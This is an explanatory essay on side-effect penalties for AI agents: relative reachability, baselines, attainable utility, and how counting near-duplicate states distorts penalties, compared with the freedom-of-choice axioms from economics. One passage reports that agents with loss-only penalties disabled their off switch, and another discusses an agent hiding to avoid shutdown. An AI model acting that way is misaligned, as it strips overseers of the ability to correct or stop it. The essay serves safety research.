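# Counting options or weighing their diversity in reachability-based side-effect penalties

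## What a reachability penalty measures

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent disturbs its surroundings. Reachability-based penalties reduce the reward when the agent makes future states of the world harder or impossible to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the best-known version, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). This penalty gives every state the same weight, so a hundred states that differ only in some trivial detail can outweigh one state that is unlike all the rest. Economists and philosophers who rank sets of options by the freedom they offer met the same problem with counting, and some of them proposed measures of diversity to address it.

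The usual illustration of a side effect is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot earns the most reward by walking through the vase. The designer can add a term for the vase, then others for the carpet and the cat, but the list could go on indefinitely. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require, which includes breaking the vase but excludes breaking eggs to make an omelette.

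### Why an agent might keep options open

Most of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, each a full description of the world at one moment; a set of actions; a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; and a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. A discount factor makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The process is deterministic if each action has exactly one possible result in each state. Researchers usually add a "no-op", an action that amounts to doing nothing.

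The case for keeping options open starts from the premise that the reward function is probably wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm, because the next reward function can fix that. But if the robot wrecks an expensive machine, every later objective that needs the machine becomes harder to achieve, including the correct one, which nobody has written down yet. So an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one, even with no information about it.

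The argument works only if the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Turner and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and their evidence comes from gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves around a small board of squares.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* without assuming that anyone made a mistake. They point out that people will probably want the agent to do something else in the same environment once it has finished. If the agent has broken the vase, it cannot later put flowers in it.

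Work on language-model agents gives similar advice, mostly in words rather than formulas. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, requires the assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to limit irreversible harm when a user's goals are unclear. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) ties the advice to uncertainty. The less confident a system is about what a person prefers, the more it should favour preserving that person's option set, the outcomes the person can still bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise considers the goals people might have, so the system doesn't need to know their actual goals. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, sorts 536 software tools into five classes by how far someone could undo a call to each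 tool. Its draft labels put 115 in the least recoverable class.

Current models do not reliably preserve their options unprompted. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built small story worlds in which reading a certain record can rule out a change that the agent needs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the record in 56% of episodes and succeeded in 67%, while the optimal policy succeeded in 91%. Adding a generic one-sentence warning under every record reduced the reading rate to 1%, which suggests that the model could work out the loss but did not usually check for it.

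### The penalised reward and its baseline

A designer could simply forbid irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because a ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making one. They subtract a penalty instead, so that at each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state the designer compares it with, d measures how much the two differ, and β sets how much the difference matters. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from the shortcut, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

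The formula does not test whether an effect was necessary, so separating necessary effects from unnecessary ones depends on the balance between β and the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This is easy enough in a gridworld, where the designer can specify good behaviour.

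In its summary of the side-effects literature, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise says that researchers set a baseline, often inaction, and penalise deviations from it. Three baselines are common.

- The **starting-state** baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
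- The **stepwise-inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Each baseline has known faults. With the starting state as baseline, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. In a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt, agents with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt before a customer could eat it, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline avoids this but can produce offsetting. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt then puts it back, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing.

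Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the incentive to offset, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, doing nothing would also result in a broken vase. Designers therefore simulate a run of no-ops from both states and compare the two runs, but this still misses some cases. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the stepwise penalty when it opens the door, and the penalty stays the same whether or not it closes the door, so it has no reason to go back. Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

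In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans regard the choice of baseline as unsolved, since a good baseline would let the agent close the door but still discourage it from returning the vase to the belt. They add that doing nothing is a terrible default for an agent driving a car on a highway.

All of this concerns the baseline. The deviation measure d determines how much one lost state counts relative to another, and the designer faces that choice with any baseline.

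### Reachability and the penalties built on it

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.99, a state that the agent can certainly reach in ten steps, and no sooner, has reachability of about 0.90. The same number is the value of x to an agent that earns 1 on arriving at y and nothing otherwise, so standard methods can compute it one step at a time. R(y; y) is 1, and for any other x, R(x; y) is γ times the expected reachability of y from the next state, under the action that makes this highest.

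Setting γ = 1 gives undiscounted reachability, where R is the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y, however long it takes. Discounted and undiscounted reachability treat repairable damage differently. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a vase that the agent can mend. If the repair is certain to work, breaking the vase doesn't change the undiscounted reachability of the intact-vase states, but it slightly lowers their discounted reachability because they are now more steps away.

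The simplest penalty is **unreachability**, 1 − R(current; baseline), the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state. Any action that makes the baseline permanently unreachable incurs the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, any damage after that step adds no penalty, which Krakovna's blog post calls a "what the hell effect". In an experiment with a box that the agent must push aside, unreachability failed with all three baselines.

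**Relative reachability** replaces the single comparison with one for every state:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σ over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The penalty measures how much less reachable states are from the agent's current state than from the baseline, averaged over all |S| states in S. A state that is more reachable from the current state counts as 0. The penalty is therefore 0 when every state is at least as reachable as it is from the baseline, and it rises with each further irreversible action that cuts off more states. An exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is infeasible in environments much larger than a gridworld, and Krakovna and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept.

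### Attainable utility and the general form

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the set of states with a set of reward functions. For each reward function, it compares the most reward the agent could obtain from the current state with the most it could obtain from the baseline. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty is the average of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)| over all reward functions r in the set, where V_r(s) is the highest discounted total of r that any policy can collect from state s.

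Both measures have the same form, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(current; baseline) = Σ over x of w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

Here x runs over some list of sources of value, V_x is the value of a state according to x, w_x is a weight, and f turns each difference into a contribution to the penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, groups the two measures the same way.

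| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x runs over | states | reward functions |
| V_x | reachability of state x | most reward obtainable under x |
| w_x | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| f | truncated difference | absolute difference |

Relative reachability with absolute differences is close to a special case of attainable utility. In that case, each state has its own reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot return to that state later in the same episode.

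The choice of f is independent of the rest of the penalty. A truncated difference, max(difference, 0), penalises only losses, while an absolute difference also penalises gains. Penalising an agent for gaining abilities may seem odd, but Turner and colleagues defend it with the example of shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, it can do nothing in the baseline. An agent that hides to avoid shutdown can achieve more than in the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

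Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. With the inaction baseline, agents with truncated penalties disabled their off switch, while agents with absolute penalties did not. However, an absolute penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

### Two vases

Krakovna and colleagues work through a small example. A room holds two vases, and the agent can break either one, but nobody can mend them. The four states are s1 (both vases whole), s2 (only vase 1 broken), s3 (only vase 2 broken) and s4 (both broken). The table gives undiscounted reachability from the state in each row to the state in each column.

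| From | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 (none broken) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 (vase 1 broken) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s3 (vase 2 broken) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s4 (both broken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has broken vase 1 and the baseline is s1. Two of the four states, s1 and s3, are reachable from the baseline but not from s2, so the penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is (1 + γ)/4, because s3 is one step away from the baseline and its loss counts for γ instead of 1. This tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

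Now suppose vase 2 would have broken without the agent, which saved it but broke vase 1. The baseline is then s3. Only s3 itself is reachable from the baseline but not from s2, so the penalty is 1/4. The agent can also reach s2, which is unreachable from s3, but truncation leaves this gain out. An absolute difference would count it too, raising the penalty to 1/2. Unreachability would be 1 under either baseline.

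Relative reachability adds up the losses in reachability and lets no gain cancel them, so it does not track the net size of the option set. In the second comparison, two states are reachable from s2 and two from s3, yet the penalty is 1/4. Lindner and colleagues are therefore slightly off when they describe relative reachability as the average reduction in the number of reachable states. Counting only losses is useful when an agent destroys one thing and supplies another, because the destruction would not show up in a measure of the total.

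In the undiscounted deterministic case, every R is 0 or 1, so each state contributes either 0 or 1/|S| to the penalty. The penalty is therefore the number of states reachable from the baseline but not from the current state, divided by the constant |S|.

A penalty that counts lost states is not proportional to the number of broken vases. With n vases, each whole or broken, there are 2ⁿ states. If all the vases are whole in the baseline, breaking one loses half of the states, breaking two loses three quarters, and breaking k loses a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ. So the first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth, even if the vases are identical.

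The equal weights can also be read as an assumption about what people might want. In the future-task approach of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a later task, which is to reach a randomly drawn state, each with probability 1/|S|. They show that if the environment is deterministic and the baseline is the same, this reward creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. An agent with that penalty therefore behaves as if people were equally likely to ask next for any state in the model.

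Nobody involved takes that literally. The 2018 paper notes that people often value the reachability of some states far more than others, and suggests a separate weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna went further, saying that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values. She said those values could enter through the weights on the reachable options and through the representation over which the designer defines the measure. With equal weights, they can enter only through the representation, and how finely it divides the world into states determines the penalty for each loss of reachability.

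## Testing a penalty with near-duplicate states

Equal weights let a penalty distinguish a large irreversible change from a small one, which an unreachability penalty cannot do. Counting states this way worked when Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a box. Counting goes wrong when a model contains many near-duplicates, which are states that differ in some recorded detail but hardly differ in anything people care about.

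### What counting gets right

Leike, Martic and colleagues designed the Box environment for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test problems for learning agents. The agent has to reach a goal square, and a box stands in the way. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. The agent can also take a path two steps longer and push the box to the right, where it can still be pushed back.

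The hidden performance function subtracts 5 from the reward if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Gallego (2026) reports in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* that the short path earns a reward of 45 but a performance of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the reward therefore gains 2 by taking the short path, which leaves the box in a corner.

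Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can return it to its old square but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 for both pushes, and the agent still takes the shorter path. Raising β doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for both pushes equally.

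Krakovna and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it with experience. In each run of 10,000 episodes, the agent began by moving at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. It also had to learn which states could be reached from which. It started by assuming that no state led to any other and updated its reachability estimates after each move. The results are averaged over 20 random seeds and scaled so that the safe detour scores 1 and pushing the box into the corner scores 0.

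With no penalty the agent scored 0. With the unreachability penalty it also scored 0, whatever the baseline. With relative reachability it came close to 1 for every baseline, as it did with attainable utility. (Nothing in this environment moves by itself, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same here.)

Counting succeeds because once a box is in the corner, no state with the box elsewhere can be reached. On AXRP, Krakovna compared this with a box next to a wall, which loses one degree of freedom but keeps others. The corner is also worse than the wall under the hidden performance function.

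Some language models still make mistakes in this simple environment. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a description of the grid and a generic instruction to reach the target efficiently. Their median performance was 38 and 35, respectively. Both medians rose to 43 when the models received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step and could rewrite their own instructions between rounds. The warnings came from the hidden performance function, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent no such signal.

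Counting reachable states can also protect another agent's options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper agent for the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of steps. The helper never learned what the leader wanted. In one gridworld, the leader wanted an apple behind a door, and only the helper could work the switch that opened it. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it went to the switch and held the door open.

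A second gridworld had the apple at the closed end of a corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a leader inside the corridor has few states within reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that a longer horizon prevented this. Replacing the count with entropy, which also reflects how likely each state is, did not change the behaviour. The count gives each empty square in the open the same weight as the square with the apple, even though those empty squares are nearly interchangeable to an agent that wants an apple.

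### The duplication test

That failure depended on the settings. There is a more direct way to look for the fault:

1. Take a state in the model and split it into n copies that differ in a detail nobody cares about. Whatever the agent could do in the original state, it can do in each copy.
2. Recompute the penalty for each action the agent might take.
3. Check whether the ranking of the actions has changed.

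The split changes nothing that matters to anyone, so a sound penalty should keep the ranking it gave before the split. The absolute numbers matter less, because if the split multiplies every penalty by the same factor, the designer can cancel the factor by adjusting β.

For relative reachability, the result depends on how the copies are spread. The simplest setting is a deterministic room with undiscounted reachability, where every state stays reachable if the agent does nothing. In this setting, the penalty for an action is the fraction of all states that it makes unreachable.

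Suppose a room holds one vase, whole or broken, and a shelf with dust in one of k patterns. The agent can rearrange the dust at any time. There are 2k states, and breaking the vase makes the k states with a whole vase unreachable. The penalty is k/(2k), or 1/2, whether the model includes one dust pattern or a million.

The copies cancel because the dust varies freely whatever happens to the vase, so it multiplies the number of lost states and the total number of states by the same k. Similarly, breaking the first of n identical vases adds 1/2 to the penalty for every n because the other vases duplicate "whole" and "broken" equally often. The Box environment has the same structure. Many of the states that the agent loses by cornering the box differ only in where the agent is standing, but the agent has the same number of squares to stand on for each position of the box, so no position gets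 extra weight.

A detail that the agent cannot change has a different effect. If the dust never moves, the agent can reach only two states from the start, the present dust pattern with the vase whole or broken. Breaking the vase makes one of the 2k states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/(2k). Every other penalty in the room shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But if the designer doesn't adjust β, recording the dust in finer detail can make the penalty too small to affect the agent's choices.

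### A drawer that the agent can seal

Now suppose the room contains a drawer of confetti. While the drawer is open, the agent can stir the confetti into any of n arrangements. It can also seal the drawer for good, which fixes the arrangement inside. There are 2n states, since the drawer is open or sealed and the confetti has one of n arrangements. The agent can reach all of them while the drawer is open. Once it seals the drawer it can reach only one, the sealed drawer as it is. The penalty for sealing is therefore

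(2n − 1)/(2n) = 1 − 1/(2n)

| Recorded arrangements or patterns | Penalty for sealing the drawer | Penalty for breaking the vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

The comparison still holds if the vase and the drawer are in the same room. The room then has 4n states, ignoring the dust. Breaking the vase makes 2n of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Sealing the drawer leaves only 2 reachable, so its penalty is again 1 − 1/(2n). With a single arrangement, the two penalties are equal. With 100 arrangements, the penalty for sealing a drawer of scrap paper is almost twice the penalty for breaking the vase, and an agent that has to do one or the other will break the vase.

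The dust and the confetti are equally trivial, but sealing the drawer ends the agent's control over the confetti, while breaking the vase leaves its control over the dust intact. This difference causes the problem. If the agent could still stir the confetti by shaking the sealed drawer, half of the states would remain reachable and the penalty would fall back to 1/2.

Recording less about the sealed drawer hardly helps. If the model has a single "sealed" state, sealing loses n of the n + 1 states, so the penalty is n/(n + 1), or 0.990 for 100 arrangements. Discounting doesn't help much either. In a room with only the drawer, where each stir or seal takes one step and γ = 0.99, the penalty for sealing is still 0.980.

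The same kind of detail could reverse the Box result. Suppose that the safe push, to the right, leaves half of the states reachable and a push into the corner leaves a tenth. Now suppose the environment also has a panel of lights that the agent can set to any of n patterns from any square, and that pushing the box to the right cuts the panel's cable. The safe push then leaves only 1/(2n) of the states reachable, because the lights are stuck, while the push into the corner still leaves a tenth. With six or more patterns, relative reachability gives the safe push the larger penalty.

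So a designer who runs the duplication test has to make the copies uneven. Relative reachability will always pass if the added details are independent, such as dust, however many there are. For the test to be informative, the designer has to add a detail that the agent can control after one action but not after another, and then increase the number of copies.

Designers may not be able to choose how many near-duplicate states there are. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict the world better, and its designers would then lose control over how finely it divides the world. In the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a contributor drew a related conclusion from relative reachability: a statistic on states is meaningful only if people's values shape the ontology, the list of things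 that a model treats as distinct. People can disagree about what belongs on that list, but the drawer example is a problem for anyone who thinks that confetti arrangements don't matter.

### Three kinds of end state

In the drawer example, one action destroys a kind of option and its variants together. It helps to separate the two.

An agent in a hall can reach any of 102 end states in one move and stay there. End states a and b are each unlike all the others. The remaining hundred, c1 to c100, are near-duplicates of one another. For example, a could be a workshop, b a library, and the c states storerooms that differ only in the number on the door. Before leaving the hall, the agent can take action X, Y or Z, each of which permanently locks some of the doors.

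| Action | What it closes off | Penalty with 102 end states | Penalty with the c states merged into one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | a | 1/102 = 0.0098 | 1/3 |
| Y | 90 of the c states | 90/102 = 0.882 | 0 |
| Z | all 100 c states | 100/102 = 0.980 | 1/3 |

The averages cover the end states but not the hall. Including the hall, with its different combinations of locked doors, would change the figures slightly but not their order. Discounting multiplies all three penalties by γ, because every end state is one move away.

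The last column reverses the duplication test by merging the hundred near-duplicate storerooms into one. X and Z then get the same penalty, and Y gets none because the agent can still reach a storeroom. Splitting that storeroom into a hundred copies raises Y's penalty far above X's. Far fewer copies would also reverse the order. If Y locks all but ten storerooms, its penalty exceeds X's once there are twelve.

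Most people would accept a larger penalty for Z than for Y, since Z locks every door that Y locks and ten more. But they would dispute a penalty for Y that is ninety times the penalty for X. After Y, the agent can still reach a workshop, a library and any of ten storerooms, whereas after X it can never reach a workshop again.

The gap between Y and Z is also too small. Locking the last ten storerooms adds 0.098 to the penalty, exactly as much as locking the first ten, even though locking the first ten leaves ninety others that would do just as well. The increases are equal because counting doesn't distinguish losing some options of a kind from losing all of them.

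X and Z are harder to compare. Each removes one of the three kinds, so someone with no view about which kind matters more would probably give them similar penalties. Someone else might think that losing a hundred storerooms is worse than losing one workshop, which could justify a larger penalty for Z, though a hundredfold difference would need further justification.

The designer cannot fix this by adjusting β. Suppose the penalty applies once, when the agent locks the doors, and X gives the agent 1 unit of task reward. To stop the agent from taking X, β has to exceed 102. The agent will then refuse to lock ninety interchangeable storerooms unless doing so gains it more than 90 units. If β is low enough that the agent will take Y for a small reward, the agent will also close off the workshop for almost no reward.

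Sampling can make things worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states in larger environments. If a designer picks ten of the 102 end states at random, the sample will omit state a about 90% of the time, and X will then incur no penalty. A sample chosen for its variety would avoid this, but the designer would first have to know which states are alike.

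### When the count would be right

A serious argument supports the counting result. Suppose each end state's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The chance that an action closes off the best end state then exactly equals its counting penalty, which is about 1% for X, 88% for Y and 98% for Z. An agent that knew nothing else about what people want would be right to avoid Y.

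Franzmeyer and colleagues support their count with a theorem of this sort by Turner and others. Suppose two actions each lead to a set of future states, and swapping pairs of states would turn the first set into part of the second. Then the second action is more likely to be optimal, for most ways of drawing the reward function at random. In the hall, Y leaves 12 end states and X leaves 101. Swapping the workshop with one of the locked storerooms makes the 12 fit inside the 101, so by this reasoning X leaves the agent better placed than Y.

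The swap is the weak point, because it treats a workshop and a storeroom as interchangeable when in the example they are not. It also lets each storeroom's value vary independently of the others. If all the storerooms share a single value and the three kinds get separate draws, the chance of closing off the best option becomes 1/3 for X, 0 for Y and 1/3 for Z, which matches the penalties with the c states merged.

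The dispute is therefore about whether someone who wants c17 would be just as happy with c18. Sometimes they wouldn't be. A hundred people might each need a storeroom, or one storeroom might hold something missing from the model, and in either case Y does real damage. But if the states are near-duplicates in the sense defined here, a large penalty for Y protects nothing that anyone wants. The assumption that every option counts separately is much older than side-effect penalties. The economists Pattanaik and Xu proved that three plausible-looking axioms imply the counting rule.

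## The axioms that reduce freedom to counting

Economists usually value an option set by its best member, because that is what a sensible person will choose. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this measure, Jill does equally well whether she can choose from a wide range of careers or only engineering. Anyone who thinks the wider range is worth something in itself needs another way to rank option sets.

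In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank option sets by freedom without using anyone's preferences. They proposed three axioms that such a ranking might plausibly meet and proved that only the counting rule meets all three. Under this rule, one option set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more members.

### Three plausible conditions

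Let A and B be non-empty sets of options drawn from a finite list. Write A ≿ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if the two offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu assume that every set ranks equal to itself and that the ranking is transitive: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. They don't assume that every two sets are comparable. The axioms are:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** {x} ∼ {y} for all options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is, so all one-option sets offer equal freedom.
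- **Strict monotonicity.** {x, y} ≻ {x} for all distinct x and y. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** For every option x that is in neither A nor B, A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an option that they share.

Because independence works in both directions, it preserves ties and strict rankings too.

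### Why only counting is left

The counting rule meets all three conditions because one-option sets have equal size, two is more than one, and adding one member to each of two sets doesn't change which is larger. The proof that no other ranking meets them starts with any ranking that satisfies the conditions and builds up from small sets. This is a slightly shortened version of Foster's proof.

1. Any two sets of one option tie, by indifference.
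2. Suppose that all sets of n options tie, and let A and B have n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, remove it from both. The remainders have n options each, so they tie, and by independence A and B tie as well.
3. If A and B share nothing, swap one member of A for a member of B and call the result C. C shares at least one option with A and one with B, so by step 2 it ties with both. By transitivity, A ∼ B. Sets of n + 1 options therefore all tie, and repeating the argument covers every size.
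4. Now take any set A and an option x outside it. Choose a member y of A. By monotonicity, {x, y} ≻ {y}. Add the other members of A to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves the ranking at each addition, so in the end A ∪ {x} ≻ A. Every extra option increases freedom.
5. If A has more members than B, choose a subset A′ of A that is the same size as B. Then A′ ∼ B by step 3 and A ≻ A′ by step 4, so A ≻ B.

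Two sets are either the same size or not, so this settles every comparison. Indifference and monotonicity apply only to sets of one or two options, and independence extends the resulting rankings to sets of any size.

Pattanaik and Xu were not recommending the result, which they call "the naive principle of simply counting" the available options in their summary. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) reports that they saw it as a sort of impossibility theorem, since the rule is too crude to accept and at least one of the axioms that lead to it must therefore be wrong.

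### A train, a blue car and a red car

Van Hees retells their example about ways to travel. By indifference, {train} ∼ {blue car}. If a red car is added to both sets, independence gives {train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}. But a traveller with a train and a car surely has more choice than one with two cars that differ only in colour.

The economist Gérard Debreu used a similar example in 1960 to object to Duncan Luce's model of choice, as Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer describe. In Luce's model, each option has a fixed value, and people choose it with a probability proportional to that value. Suppose someone who is offered any two of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train chooses each half the time. The model then predicts that they will choose each a third of the time when all three are available. Debreu pointed out that they may well choose the train more often than either bus, since the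 buses are nearly the same option. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, cite a much earlier parallel from Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is worth more than a stone but that two angels need not be worth more than an angel and a stone.

In the travel example, the indifference axiom ranks having only the train equal to having only the blue car, which seems fair if freedom means having a choice. Amartya Sen objected that this seems less fair when the single options differ greatly in quality. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, contrasts a life with enough food and basic liberties with one of starvation and repression. But this objection is unrelated to how similar the options are, and both the train and the car are decent ways to travel.

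Monotonicity implies that adding a red car to a blue one increases freedom. The increase can be arbitrarily small, so the axiom is wrong only if colour makes no difference at all. Independence fails because what an option adds depends on which options are already available. A red car gives someone who has only a train a new way to travel, but it gives someone who already has a blue car only another colour.

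Pattanaik and Xu drew the same conclusion. Klemisch-Ahlert quotes them as saying that the "major failure" of independence is to ignore how close or similar the alternatives are.

Foster instead attributes the counting result to indifference, because weakening the other two axioms leaves little besides counting. He splits independence into a part about adding a shared option and a part about removing one, and keeps only the first, which he regards as beyond dispute. He also weakens monotonicity, so that adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it. The rankings that satisfy these conditions and indifference are counts capped at some number k, so freedom increases with each option up to k and then stays constant. A cap of 1 makes all sets equal, and a cap at the full number of options gives ordinary counting.

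This seems wrong as a diagnosis of the near-duplicate problem. The part of independence that Foster keeps is enough to make {train, red car} tie with {blue car, red car}. Giving up indifference doesn't avoid the problem either. If the train alone offers at least as much freedom as the blue car alone, then adding a second, almost identical train to both implies that two trains offer at least as much freedom as a train and a car. If the blue car ranks at least as high as the train, then adding the red car to both implies that two cars offer at least as much freedom as a train and a car. So whenever the single options are comparable, adding a near-duplicate of one of them to both produces a bad ranking. Aquinas's example has this form, since he starts by ranking the angel above the stone.

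### The same assumption in relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues started from a formula rather than from axioms, but their penalty satisfies the same conditions. In a deterministic environment with undiscounted reachability, let B be the set of states reachable from the baseline and K the set reachable from the current state. The penalty is then

d = (|B| − |B ∩ K|) / |S|

For a given baseline, |B| and |S| are fixed, so the penalty follows the counting rule and ranks outcomes by |B ∩ K|, the number of baseline options that remain open. If two outcomes have equal penalties and the agent could keep one more state in both, the penalties remain equal, even if that state is a storeroom and the agent already keeps a hundred storerooms in one outcome and none in the other.

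The assumption also appears in the original sum. The term for a state s depends only on how reachable s itself is from the baseline and from the current state, so it has the same value whether s is the only storeroom left in the building or one of a hundred.

Discounting doesn't change this. Reachability can then take any value between 0 and 1, so a state can belong to the option set to some degree. Foster considers a similar extension to "fuzzy" sets and conjectures that versions of the three axioms would again lead to a sum in which each term depends only on one option's degree of membership.

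Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which gives up indifference but keeps independence. This only partly solves the problem. In the three-kinds example, a designer could give the workshop and the library a weight of 1/3 each and every storeroom a weight of 1/300. The penalties are then 1/3 for X, which closes off the workshop, 0.30 for Y, which locks 90 storerooms, and 1/3 for Z, which locks all 100. This is far better than penalizing Y ninety times as much as X, and it puts the actions in a sensible order. But the penalty for Y is still nine tenths of the penalty for X, although ten equivalent storerooms remain open.

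No other choice of fixed weights would solve this. Suppose the storerooms' weights add up to W. The penalty for locking all but one is W minus the weight of the room left open, which averages 0.99W over the hundred possible choices of that room. Leaving one storeroom open therefore reduces the penalty for locking them all by only 1% on average. If the designer put all the weight on c1, locking the other 99 would carry no penalty, but locking c1 alone would carry the same penalty as locking all hundred. For the penalty to be small for the first 99 losses and large for the last, whichever room comes last, each storeroom's contribution has to depend on the others.

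### Giving up an axiom

Klemisch-Ahlert studied weighted sums of this kind as a way to drop indifference. She also found that the ranking of two sets is the same under every choice of positive weights only when one set contains the other. Ranking sets by inclusion therefore satisfies monotonicity and independence without any judgement about weights, and it never ranks two cars as equal to a train and a car. But it leaves most pairs of sets unranked, including that one.

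Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, replaced monotonicity. They imagine a diner who has never eaten monkfish and whose meal may be picked from the menu by chance. Adding monkfish could then make the menu worse. Their axioms lead to ranking menus only by how many unfamiliar options they contain, with fewer being better. This is still a counting rule, and it too ignores how similar the options are. The example also shows that monotonicity tacitly assumes the person controls which option comes about.

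The more direct response is to replace independence. Klemisch-Ahlert's second proposal does this by representing options as points in a space with one dimension for each measurable characteristic. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. Adding an option outside the hull increases freedom, and adding one inside leaves it unchanged. Shifting or reflecting the whole set also leaves freedom unchanged, so one set offers at least as much freedom as another if shifts and reflections can make the second hull fit inside the first. A blue car and a red car would lie close together, with the train farther away, so a set containing the train and a car would have a wider range than one containing the two cars.

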